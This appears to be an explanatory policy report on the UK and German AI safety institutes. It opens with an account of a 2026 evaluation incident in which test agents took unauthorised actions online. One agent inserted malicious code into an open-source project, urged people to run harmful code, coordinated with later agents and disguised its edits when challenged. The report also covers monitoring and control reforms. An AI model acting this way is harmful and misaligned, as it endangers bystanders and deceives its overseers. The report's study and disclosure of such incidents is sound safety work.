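In a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people or organisations. During the comparison, in July 2026, one agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project.

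Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. It went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent of each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing what it had set up, and later agents found and followed the instructions. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

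That agent also messaged real people to persuade them to run harmful code. When somebody publicly challenged its contribution to the open-source project, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. As far as the institute could tell, it deceived people as one way of trying to solve the challenge it had been set.

The activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every related run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. People outside the institute helped prevent it. A volunteer maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. The institute acknowledged that in several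 cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

The institute also acknowledged its own part. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so the agents had not broken out of their sandbox. The institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. Staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to treat going outside the permitted scope as the only way to solve the challenge, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound.

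It is uncertain how much the incident reveals about the models. The institute could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, or how far it took the situation for a fictional test. If it thought everything was staged, its conduct looks less sinister, but it was still dealing with a real maintainer.

The institute informed GitHub, the platform where most of this took place, and helped it remove what the agent had left behind. It also contacted others affected. In August it published its account with a 35-page technical report. It also said it would work with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, on an outside review. This matters because the institute had otherwise investigated itself.

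Specialists disagreed about how serious the lapse was, but agreed that the agents should have been monitored. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, compared it with incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which test agents had also reached real systems. He told Scientific American that the causes differed but nobody had been monitoring the agents in any of them, and "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of the disclosure, but thought that monitoring designed for the purpose should have been running from the start.

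AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes with the NCSC's support. Internet access is no longer the default, and staff must justify it for each evaluation. AISI added monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. It also now designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. The pause had left the government, which relies on AISI for warnings about AI hacking, without the institute's most demanding hacking tests for about two months.

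In the meantime, the testers used simulation as a partial substitute. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, they tested whether it would do what Mythos 5 had done by having other language models simulate the whole setting, including the internet, so that the agent's attacks could not touch anything real. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's filters again switched off, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Simulation protects bystanders, but a model that recognises it may behave differently from one that believes the people are real.

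## How did Britain tie its institute to economic growth?

British ministers from both main parties have argued that the institute helps the economy by making AI safe enough for people to trust and use. None of them gave the institute the job of promoting the industry. Other parts of government do that, and since February 2025 they have also made cooperation agreements with companies whose models the institute tests.

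### Sunak's argument in 2023

In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said that if Britain led the world in safe AI, it would attract more of the jobs and investment from the technology. He also said his government would not rush to regulate. An institute suited both aims because it gave Britain something no other country had yet and placed no obligations on companies. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called it "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest", according to a later article in SC Magazine UK.

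Sunak expected the economic benefit to come from Britain's reputation, so the institute's staff only had to study risks.

### Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan

After Labour won the July 2024 election, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, looked to AI for much of the growth he had promised. The technology investor Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published on 13 January 2025. Ministers agreed to take all of them forward, with slight reservations about two, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025).

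Clifford listed flexible regulation and British leadership on AI safety through the institute among the "crucial prerequisites" for benefiting from AI. Without them, he wrote, the plan's ambition would not be credible. He argued that Britain also had to lead in building and using AI. In its response to the plan, the government promised to expand Britain's sovereign computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030.

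The government itself said the AI Opportunities Action Plan dealt more with productivity and growth than with safety. *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes the same shift in tone, from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". Sunak had presented safety as the thing that would make Britain stand out, while Clifford treated it as something Britain already had and could build on.

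### The renaming of February 2025

A month later, on 14 February, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced it at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after the Paris summit on AI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release issued that day, sets out the main changes:

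- The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.
- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.
- The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier AI.

The criminal misuse team's early work included ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that reports of such material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes it, had quadrupled in a year. Kyle, who had mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek earlier in the speech, also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let people download them.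 He said Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly. The institute has since published some findings on Chinese models.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, likewise said it had focused on security from the start.

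This was true of most of the work. In the 2023 founding document, ministers had already asked for tests of hacking, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. But they had also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under "societal impacts". In the press notice for the launch, they promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely. Kyle therefore did narrow the remit by removing a subject his predecessors had deliberately included.

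He kept loss of control in the institute's remit, although the word "security" might suggest an interest only in hackers and hostile states. In Munich he said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The institute's May 2025 research agenda included autonomous systems as well as hacking, dangerous science and the new work on crime. It also covered models' influence on people, so the institute had not given up social questions altogether. Its staff have since built the tests of self-copying and sabotage that are now central to its work on loss of control.

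Much of the rest of the link to growth lay in how the government presented the institute. Kyle said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and his department mentioned growth in the title of a press release about weapons and crime. He described the institute's staff as scientists who did not decide what counted as bias. This may have helped protect them from the argument, then prominent in American politics, that AI safety was a cover for censorship.

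### Objections to the new name

TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that "safety" was the broader term because it covered AI's effects on society as well as immediate threats from hackers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how AI affects people, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. A biased AI system that screens job applications, for example, could reject thousands of qualified women even if nobody had attacked it.

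TechRadar also repeated a claim that the government's January 2025 plan never mentioned safety. TechRadar's description suggests that this plan was the Action Plan. If so, the claim is wrong, because Clifford named the AI Safety Institute in it.

In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the parliamentary committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) answered the complaint about bias. He said his department was addressing bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checking that an AI system does what its supplier promises). Giving different risks to different teams is reasonable, and the institute's chemists and hackers were not obviously the right people to study bias in hiring. But the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias, which is different from testing a frontier model for bias before its release. Kyle's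 answer also relied on his department, which the government abolished 17 months later.

### Agreements with AI companies

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic. The Sovereign AI unit arranged it; Clifford had recommended creating this new team to increase Britain's stake in frontier AI. Under his plan, the state could offer partner companies several things, including valuable datasets and help for talented staff who want to move to Britain, according to *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a summary by BCS, the professional body for computing.

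Under the agreement, Anthropic and the government would share ideas on how AI could improve public services and help scientists make discoveries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would explore how its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies, and would continue to work with the institute on evaluating AI. Kyle's department wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. In July 2025 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered investment in computing infrastructure, the use of AI in public services and closer exchange of technical information with the institute. A partnership with Google DeepMind followed in December.

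The unit and the institute had separate jobs, but both belonged to Kyle's department. Kyle was therefore responsible for the staff who looked for dangers in Anthropic's models, while also hoping that the company would invest in Britain and improve British public services. The announcement gave Anthropic no say over test results. The institute later published an unflattering account of how Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved in the July 2026 incident, which suggests that the agreement had not made the institute reluctant to criticise the company.

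### Does testing speed up adoption?

Kyle based his economic case for the institute on the idea that AI can raise productivity only if companies and public services use it. "Businesses will only use these technologies if they can trust them," he said in Munich. Independent testers find dangers, developers fix them, and customers have more reason to trust the product. He also assured companies that the testing was not a barrier to market access or a "blocker to innovation".

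Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made much the same argument in *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026. It used estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. The committee calculated that the upper figure would mean up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The MPs thought that Britain would get the full benefit only if people trusted AI, and that recent incidents, in which AI agents had escaped test environments and entered government systems, had damaged that trust.

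These figures describe what AI might add to the economy, but Kyle gave no estimate of how much of that depends on the institute. The institute's work may do little to reassure many customers. A company that wants a model to handle its payroll will worry about mistakes, leaks of personal data and perhaps discrimination, while the institute mostly studies other risks. Kyle had removed one of these concerns from its remit. The institute also refuses to certify any system as safe, and many of its findings are discouraging.

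The argument is stronger for hacking. Banks and hospitals have good reason to care whether criminals could use a new model to break into their networks, and a warning from the institute gives them time to prepare. Fewer successful attacks would make it easier for them to rely on AI.

The case for investment is different, because the testing itself could become an export. The committee thought Britain had the expertise and start-ups to sell AI assurance to the world. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government expressed a similar hope for verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Several leading organisations in this field are already in Britain. If that market grows, the institute could help the economy by training specialists and publishing its methods, even if it has little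 effect on how quickly other businesses adopt AI.

### The missing frontier AI bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out its planned laws. But neither the speech nor its briefing notes explained what developers would have to do, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

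In January 2025 ministers promised to consult that spring on regulating frontier models. They also intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The institute would then have had a basis in an act of Parliament, so a later minister could not have closed it or changed its basic duties by announcement alone. It would not necessarily have gained a right to see models.

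Ministers had planned a bill to put duties on AI developers, but it never came. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) called it "conspicuously absent" from the speech of 13 May 2026. Starmer's government instead offered a Regulating for Growth Bill, with powers to create "sandboxes". Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that these let businesses try out new products, including AI, in real settings under controlled conditions.

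### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 with different priorities, such as the cost of living and more power for the regions. The business department took over AI adoption in the economy, while the institute moved to the centre of government. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), a journalist warned that Burnham might be spreading AI policy so thinly that nobody could keep control of it.

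In the Cabinet Office, the institute still works alongside officials who promote AI, as it did under Sunak and Starmer. In the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government announced an AI Taskforce to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. The Cabinet Office also became responsible for getting the public sector to use AI.

After several incidents with AI agents that autumn, ministers talked more about protection. Narayan (2026) called protecting the public the government's first responsibility in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October. He reported that Britain had worked with developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Growth now came near the end of the statement, where he wrote that Britain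 should seize AI's potential for "good growth" while withstanding its risks.

Narayan was less definite about a law. In a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, at Labour's conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought he was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also does little about the risks of models that companies train abroad and then offer to British users.

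Ministers sought narrower powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. More detailed rules and a consultation with industry were to follow. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) claimed that the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The powers Smith describes go far beyond the government's stated purpose, although broad wording could allow ministers to do more than they currently intend.

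In *Guardrails for growth*, Byrne's committee used the government's own economic argument to call for legislation. The MPs reasoned that if growth depends on trust, the government needs a way to act on what its testers find. They praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a developer disagree about a risk. They identified ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models or halt their deployment.

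On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law for frontier AI and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty. He told the BBC that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also said that dealing with AI risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

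The 17-day interruption in September gives his fear some support. But Britain had no frontier AI law then, so the absence of a law had not protected its access. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That would give the government some leverage over a company that wants British customers, though the company could release its newest models elsewhere first.

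## What has Germany decided about its institute?

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI safety institute, which began work in Berlin on 31 August. The institute advises the government and has no regulatory powers. The government has not yet chosen the institute's permanent site or legal form, and in late October it still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's staff or funding.

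### How the idea reached the National Security Council

*Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, March 2025) made an early case for a German institute. Fox and Leicht wrote it for the KIRA Center, a German think tank that studies the risks of AI. They said Germany and Italy were the only governments that had signed the Seoul statement but were still outside the international network of institutes. They wanted a body with at most three jobs: spotting new trends in AI, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on AI-enabled threats.

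Fox and Leicht argued that Germany needed its own institute even though it can read what other institutes publish for free. They doubted that Britain or the United States would always share critical findings in time, especially findings that mainly concerned their own national interests. An ally that wanted to warn Germany would also need a contact in the German government who could judge the findings and knew what to do about them.

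Fox and Leicht didn't think the EU's AI Office could fill the gap, because it is a regulator and has no national security mandate. Pralle and colleagues add that the AI Act defines a systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, not by how exposed any one member state is. For example, a model unusually good at breaking into software that only German town halls use would be a serious problem for Germany but perhaps a minor one for the EU.

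The government took another 15 months to decide. In the meantime, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and let the British institute assess it. CERTAIN, a research centre for trusted AI, said in its post *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* that this had given the question "new urgency". Germany's cybersecurity authority was already discussing an institute with the digital and interior ministries.

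Wählisch recalls that the idea reached a wider audience through the debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against Germany's financial system. The British evaluation gave some grounds for concern, but the model's success on a weakly defended test network is limited evidence that it could breach a large bank. German authorities had not tested the model themselves and could not say how far the danger went beyond what the British evaluation had shown.

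Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, cites Mythos as a sign that AI now directly affects national security. The association thought Germany was poorly prepared, partly because the government did not know in detail what frontier models can do.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the National Security Council, which includes ministers and security agency representatives, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The council wanted the institute to pool German expertise on advanced models and cooperate with similar bodies abroad. dpa's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (2026) reported that the institute would assess opportunities as well as risks. Still, Pralle and colleagues read the decision as mainly about what advanced models mean for Germany's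 cybersecurity, which fits the earlier debate.

The industry welcomed the decision. In a statement the next day, Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, said Germany was drawing level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France (Bitkom, 2026). Three weeks later, the German AI association KI Bundesverband filed an entry in parliament's lobbying register, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026). Besides an institute, the association wanted Germany and Europe to build their own AI systems for detecting, analysing and stopping cyberattacks.

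The institute opened "without a photo call", according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Its official name is AISI Deutschland, and heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) gave its motto as "AI must remain controllable". A digital ministry spokesperson had reportedly confirmed in early August that the institute was already operating, so the opening was mostly an announcement.

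### A virtual institute, for now

The government calls the institute "virtual" in its first phase. The institute draws on the staff and expertise of two existing authorities, which the government calls its "nucleus". The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority, covers security. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), best known for regulating energy and telecommunications, covers safety.

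German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both "safety" and "security", which may be why officials borrow the English terms. Security here mostly concerns people who use AI to attack others, such as criminals who get a model to break into a hospital's network. Safety includes harm a model might do without an attacker, for instance by ignoring its operators' instructions. The two can overlap. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's server, both authorities would have reason to investigate.

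*Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), from the city's economic promotion website Invest in Berlin, summarises the government's announcement. The two authorities are examining leading models, especially their hacking abilities and, increasingly, the risk of losing control of them. The digital ministry (BMDS) and the interior ministry jointly set up the institute. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted it to move as fast as the technology, while interior minister Alexander Dobrindt stressed that people must be able to control AI.

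In the second phase, the BMDS intends to give the institute more capacity and a wider range of subjects. It has not said exactly what the new limits will be.

| | First phase, since August 2026 | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Berlin | Undecided |
| Legal form | None of its own; draws on the BSI and BNetzA | Undecided |
| Subjects | Mainly hacking and loss of control | Broader, including the opportunities AI brings |
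| Regulatory powers | None | None planned |

The institute's location was the most publicly debated of these questions, because several states and cities wanted to host it. Saarbrücken, the capital of Saarland, has a university, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a large cybersecurity research centre and two Max Planck Institutes. The BSI and BNetzA also have branch offices there. Saarland's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, which might have included paying the institute's rent for a time. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, favoured Dresden or Darmstadt.

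According to reports that Pralle and colleagues cite, the government chose Berlin for the first phase so that the institute would be close to the government's work. They think this was sensible and would choose Berlin for the second phase too. An adviser who must brief several ministers at short notice, sometimes with classified material, benefits from being near them. Germany made a similar argument when it moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Bavaria to Berlin.

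But Germany has long spread its federal institutions around the country, and Saarland wants the institute to help turn its economy towards technology. The state's economy minister said he would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, based strictly on its merits, and that Saarland would try again in the second phase. That may be harder by then, because if the institute has recruited specialists who have settled in Berlin, some of them will probably leave rather than move.

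### Advice without powers

The institute's task is to give the government scientific and technical advice and help it assess strategic risks. The government also wants a structured way to pass security-relevant findings to businesses and civil society. For example, if testers learned that a new model could exploit a common type of industrial software, both ministers and the factories that use the software would need to know. The BSI has said that the institute will not regulate companies or carry out market surveillance (checking that products on sale comply with the law).

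These decisions do not specify who must act on a warning. Wählisch wants Germany to decide which authority can demand that a developer correct a problem, when the BSI, the BNetzA or the EU's AI Office must be involved, and when the public should be told. Without such a procedure, he warns, the institute could do impressive research that has no effect.

The current arrangement could make this easier in one respect, since the BSI and BNetzA already have powers. An official who sees a dangerous result may work in the same building as someone who can act on it. But that closeness also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they share.

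### Which risks should it study?

Bitkom wants the institute to study only what frontier models could do to Germany's national security and sovereignty. It lists four main dangers:

- offensive hacking
- misuse to develop weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- mass manipulation

The institute would leave employment law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. Fox and Leicht also wanted it to leave out AI's general effects on society.

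Researchers at the DFKI want a wider remit. Wählisch reports that it would cover privacy, ethics and human oversight, as well as the use of AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement. Three DFKI researchers, Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski, developed a detailed concept for an institute with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, the cybersecurity centre in Saarbrücken. Their concept is probably the broader design that Pralle and colleagues date to October 2025. Baum said another stand-alone centre would further fragment German AI research. He wanted a "roof with interfaces" connecting frontier developers, German industry, universities, standards bodies and the authorities.

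These proposals would lead to different work. Suppose a German hospital uses a general AI model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. A Bitkom-style institute might test whether hackers could use the same model to shut the hospital down. The DFKI researchers would also want to know whether the model ranked some patients too low, and whether the doctors could notice and overrule it. Ranking errors would probably affect more patients, though an attack could do more damage in a single day.

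Bitkom's main argument is that a narrow mission would help the institute resist political capture and keep its technical reputation. This is somewhat persuasive for a new body that has to compete for a small number of specialists. For the same reason, Bitkom would also keep AI competitiveness and data centre expansion out of the institute's mission, although Bitkom's members would benefit from both. Other parts of government could consult the institute's experts on these subjects.

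However, Bitkom has a stake in how broad the institute's scope is. It represents more than 2,300 companies, including most of the large international technology firms, and many of them would prefer that another public body did not examine how they treat workers and customers. Its list also doesn't cleanly separate security threats from social harms, since mass manipulation is both. The argument that other authorities already cover privacy or employment is only partly convincing, because an authority can be legally responsible for a problem without having staff who can test a frontier model.

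Lending experts to those authorities might satisfy some of the DFKI researchers' concerns without giving the institute responsibility for every subject. For now, the institute's work is much closer to Bitkom's list. That could change in the second phase, when the BMDS plans to broaden the institute's subjects and have it study AI's opportunities.

The government also has to decide which models the institute should study. The AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk would be a convenient limit, but Pralle and colleagues think it would miss some specialised models. They give the example of genome language models, which are trained on genetic sequences and might help someone design a dangerous pathogen even though they cannot hold a conversation. They also warn that too wide a definition could leave the institute with more models than it can study properly.

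### Would developers trust the two agencies?

The Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA) has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany. By its own account, it coordinates the work of other authorities and supervises products in sectors that had no such regulation before (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Established regulators remain responsible for their own areas, such as finance, and the BSI has separate enforcement powers in information security.

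A developer might therefore hesitate to show its secrets to an institute that these agencies run. Suppose a company voluntarily gives the institute an unreleased model and internal safety results that reveal a serious weakness. The BNetzA could not penalise the company under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the European Commission enforces those. But the BNetzA can ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate for the BNetzA's own market surveillance. Pralle and colleagues worry that developers would see a risk that information they had shared to help with research could contribute to a Commission case against them.

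Their remedy is for the institute to give the BSI and BNetzA only general findings about frontier AI, and no confidential information about a particular developer. This would be straightforward for a separate institute but is awkward in the first phase, when the institute relies on these agencies' own staff. An official could keep a file from colleagues in the enforcement department, but the developer would have to trust the agency to enforce that separation itself.

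The uncertain second phase adds to the problem, because a developer that agrees to share a model now can't be sure what the institute will become. Pralle and colleagues think companies need to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or a body that may move closer to regulation.

The government's choice still has practical advantages. The agencies already had experts and offices, so the institute could start less than three months after the decision. The BSI's statement that the institute will not regulate should also reassure developers somewhat. At least one developer supported the idea before the opening. In *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), a lobbying register entry of 5 August, OpenAI backed a German institute and offered its experience from abroad. That is encouraging, though supporting an institute is a much smaller commitment for a developer than handing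 over an unreleased model.

Bitkom thinks frontier developers voluntarily share unreleased models with the British institute because they benefit from its skill at testing them. If that is right, a separate German institute with mediocre testers would also struggle to get access. Independence from regulators would not guarantee access either, as the British institute found when its access was interrupted for 17 days in September.

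Pralle and colleagues do not name a developer that has refused to work with Germany because of the BNetzA or the BSI, so the size of this problem is uncertain. But the precaution they suggest would take little effort, and a company whose confidential results have been used against it will be hard to win back.

### Could a state-owned company pay more?

The government wants world-class experts, but ordinary German public-sector pay may not attract them. Fox and Leicht, Bitkom, and Pralle and colleagues therefore all favour making the institute a GmbH, a German limited liability company, owned by the federal government. The task would remain public, but an organisation under private law would carry it out.

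Their model is SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which is wholly owned by the federal government. SPRIND funds risky projects that could lead to major new technologies, and it often has to hire people and approve funding quickly.

A GmbH would remove the first obstacle to higher pay, because the collective agreements for public employees do not bind it in the same way as a federal authority. But changing the institute's legal form would not be enough by itself, because a second rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, normally stops organisations that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees.

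A special law from 2023 lets SPRIND itself decide to pay more than this rule allows where compelling reasons require it. Legislators reasoned that employers in highly competitive fields have to negotiate quickly and be able to make binding offers. A good candidate may take another job while a ministry is still considering an exception.

The same law lets SPRIND carry up to 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation into later years or move it between approved purposes. If the AI institute had €60 million a year and the same rule, it could manage €18 million this way. It might save some of the money in a quiet year and spend it on computing when a new model needed urgent tests. Pralle and colleagues consider this flexibility useful because priorities in AI testing can change within weeks, while public budgets run for a year.

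Pralle and colleagues support the idea but are cautious about what it would achieve. The GmbH would need its own legislation to get SPRIND's freedoms, and they leave open whether a public authority could get similar ones. The British institute offers higher pay while remaining within government, which suggests that it could. German employment and budget law is different, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it shows that a separate company is not the only way to pay specialists well.

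A GmbH would not necessarily be independent of ministers either. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the executive director, receive extensive information and be able to give instructions. These are democratic safeguards, as Pralle and colleagues say, but a minister could also use them to discourage an embarrassing publication. Wählisch wants the institute to have stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. If parliament created the company by law, it could include protections for both.

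Bitkom proposed that the cabinet set up the GmbH quickly, followed by a law to permit higher pay and, later, access to classified information. This would save time, but the institute might have to recruit its first experts before it could offer the higher salaries that justified making it a company. Bitkom expects the mission and the quality of the work to attract top specialists more than money, although it wants the institute to be able to pay above the public-sector scale.

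### Funding and staff

Fox and Leicht suggested a budget of around €60 million a year. Bitkom asked for at least €100 million over the first two years (€50 million a year) and at least €75 million a year after that. Both based their figures on the British institute's budget. A German institute would need money for secure computing equipment as well as salaries, because a developer is unlikely to hand a valuable model to an organisation that cannot protect it.

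Bitkom wanted the government to release this money in stages, as the institute recruited people with the right technical reputation. The first recruit would be a technical leader whom other leading researchers respected enough to join. Bitkom also wanted the most senior politicians to help with recruitment, as the British prime minister had done in 2023. The government instead began with the expertise already at the two agencies, which was quicker but does not yet provide the team Bitkom had in mind.

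The government has not committed to any of these long-term budgets. On 27 October, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government, answering a parliamentary question, had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, and would build it up step by step. In July, the government had also been unable to give parliament details of the institute's permanent legal form. The existing budgets of the BSI and BNetzA probably cover much of the first phase.

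Pralle and colleagues cover the institute's opening but mention no director, staff number, separate budget or published evaluation. The government has described the institute's work as examining leading models and holding exchanges with institutions in France and Britain and with the EU's AI Office. Pralle and colleagues write that until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend substantially on what partner institutions abroad are willing to share. Fox and Leicht had hoped that a German institute would end that dependence.

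## How does Germany's digital ministry link AI safety to innovation?

Germany's digital ministry, the BMDS, promotes the AI industry and set up the new institute with the interior ministry. Its minister, Karsten Wildberger, argues that trustworthy technology will sell better and that Germany should build more of it at home. He has spoken more about AI's dangers since July 2026, when an AI agent escaped from a test at OpenAI, but he took this as another reason to build a European AI industry.

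### Volker Wissing and the 2023 paper

Until May 2025 the minister responsible was Volker Wissing, who also ran transport. In *AI is the Key to European Competitiveness*, he cited a German Economic Institute estimate that AI could add €330 billion to the German economy over ten years. He warned that companies that failed to use AI profitably would struggle to compete. He also wanted Europe to keep its sovereignty, mainly in relation to autocracies, which he said Russia's war against Ukraine had shown to be unreliable partners.

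In November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Germany, France and Italy agreed on a joint paper about the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. The main dispute was over foundation models, general models that other companies adapt into products. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers. The three governments preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Reuters, which saw the paper. Developers would publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, though the EU could introduce them later if developers broke the codes.

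Wissing welcomed the agreement because he wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Under this approach, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have legal duties, while the developer of the language model inside it would follow a code of conduct. The agreement also had a commercial motive, because Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral were trying to catch up with much richer American developers, and fixed legal costs are harder for small companies to bear.

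The three governments reasoned that the risks lay in how people applied AI. That reasoning works fairly well for hiring software but less well for hacking, because a model that can break into a company's network has that ability before anyone builds a product with it. A company that adapts the model may be unable to remove the ability. EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models the following month. Germany's institute now tests models directly, which makes little sense unless some of the risk is in the model itself. The institute cannot regulate models, so Germany could found it without giving up Wissing's objection to binding rules.

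### Build it, not just buy it

Wildberger, a former chief executive of the electronics retailer Ceconomy, took over the new digital ministry (BMDS), whose mission is to modernise the state, cut bureaucracy and use AI to drive growth. Its *Shaping AI* web page has the motto "safe, sovereign, competitive" and quotes his best-known line, that AI will be a great engine of growth "but only for those who build it, not just buy it".

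He used that line when he opened a European summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, crediting it to a leading AI researcher he had met. Wildberger (2025), in *Eröffnungsrede beim Gipfel zur Europäischen Digitalen Souveränität*, defined sovereignty as having choices, so that others cannot use Europe's dependence on a single technology or supplier against it. He wanted the German state to be an "anchor customer", a large and reliable early buyer that helps a young company grow, but said he did not want to shut out foreign companies.

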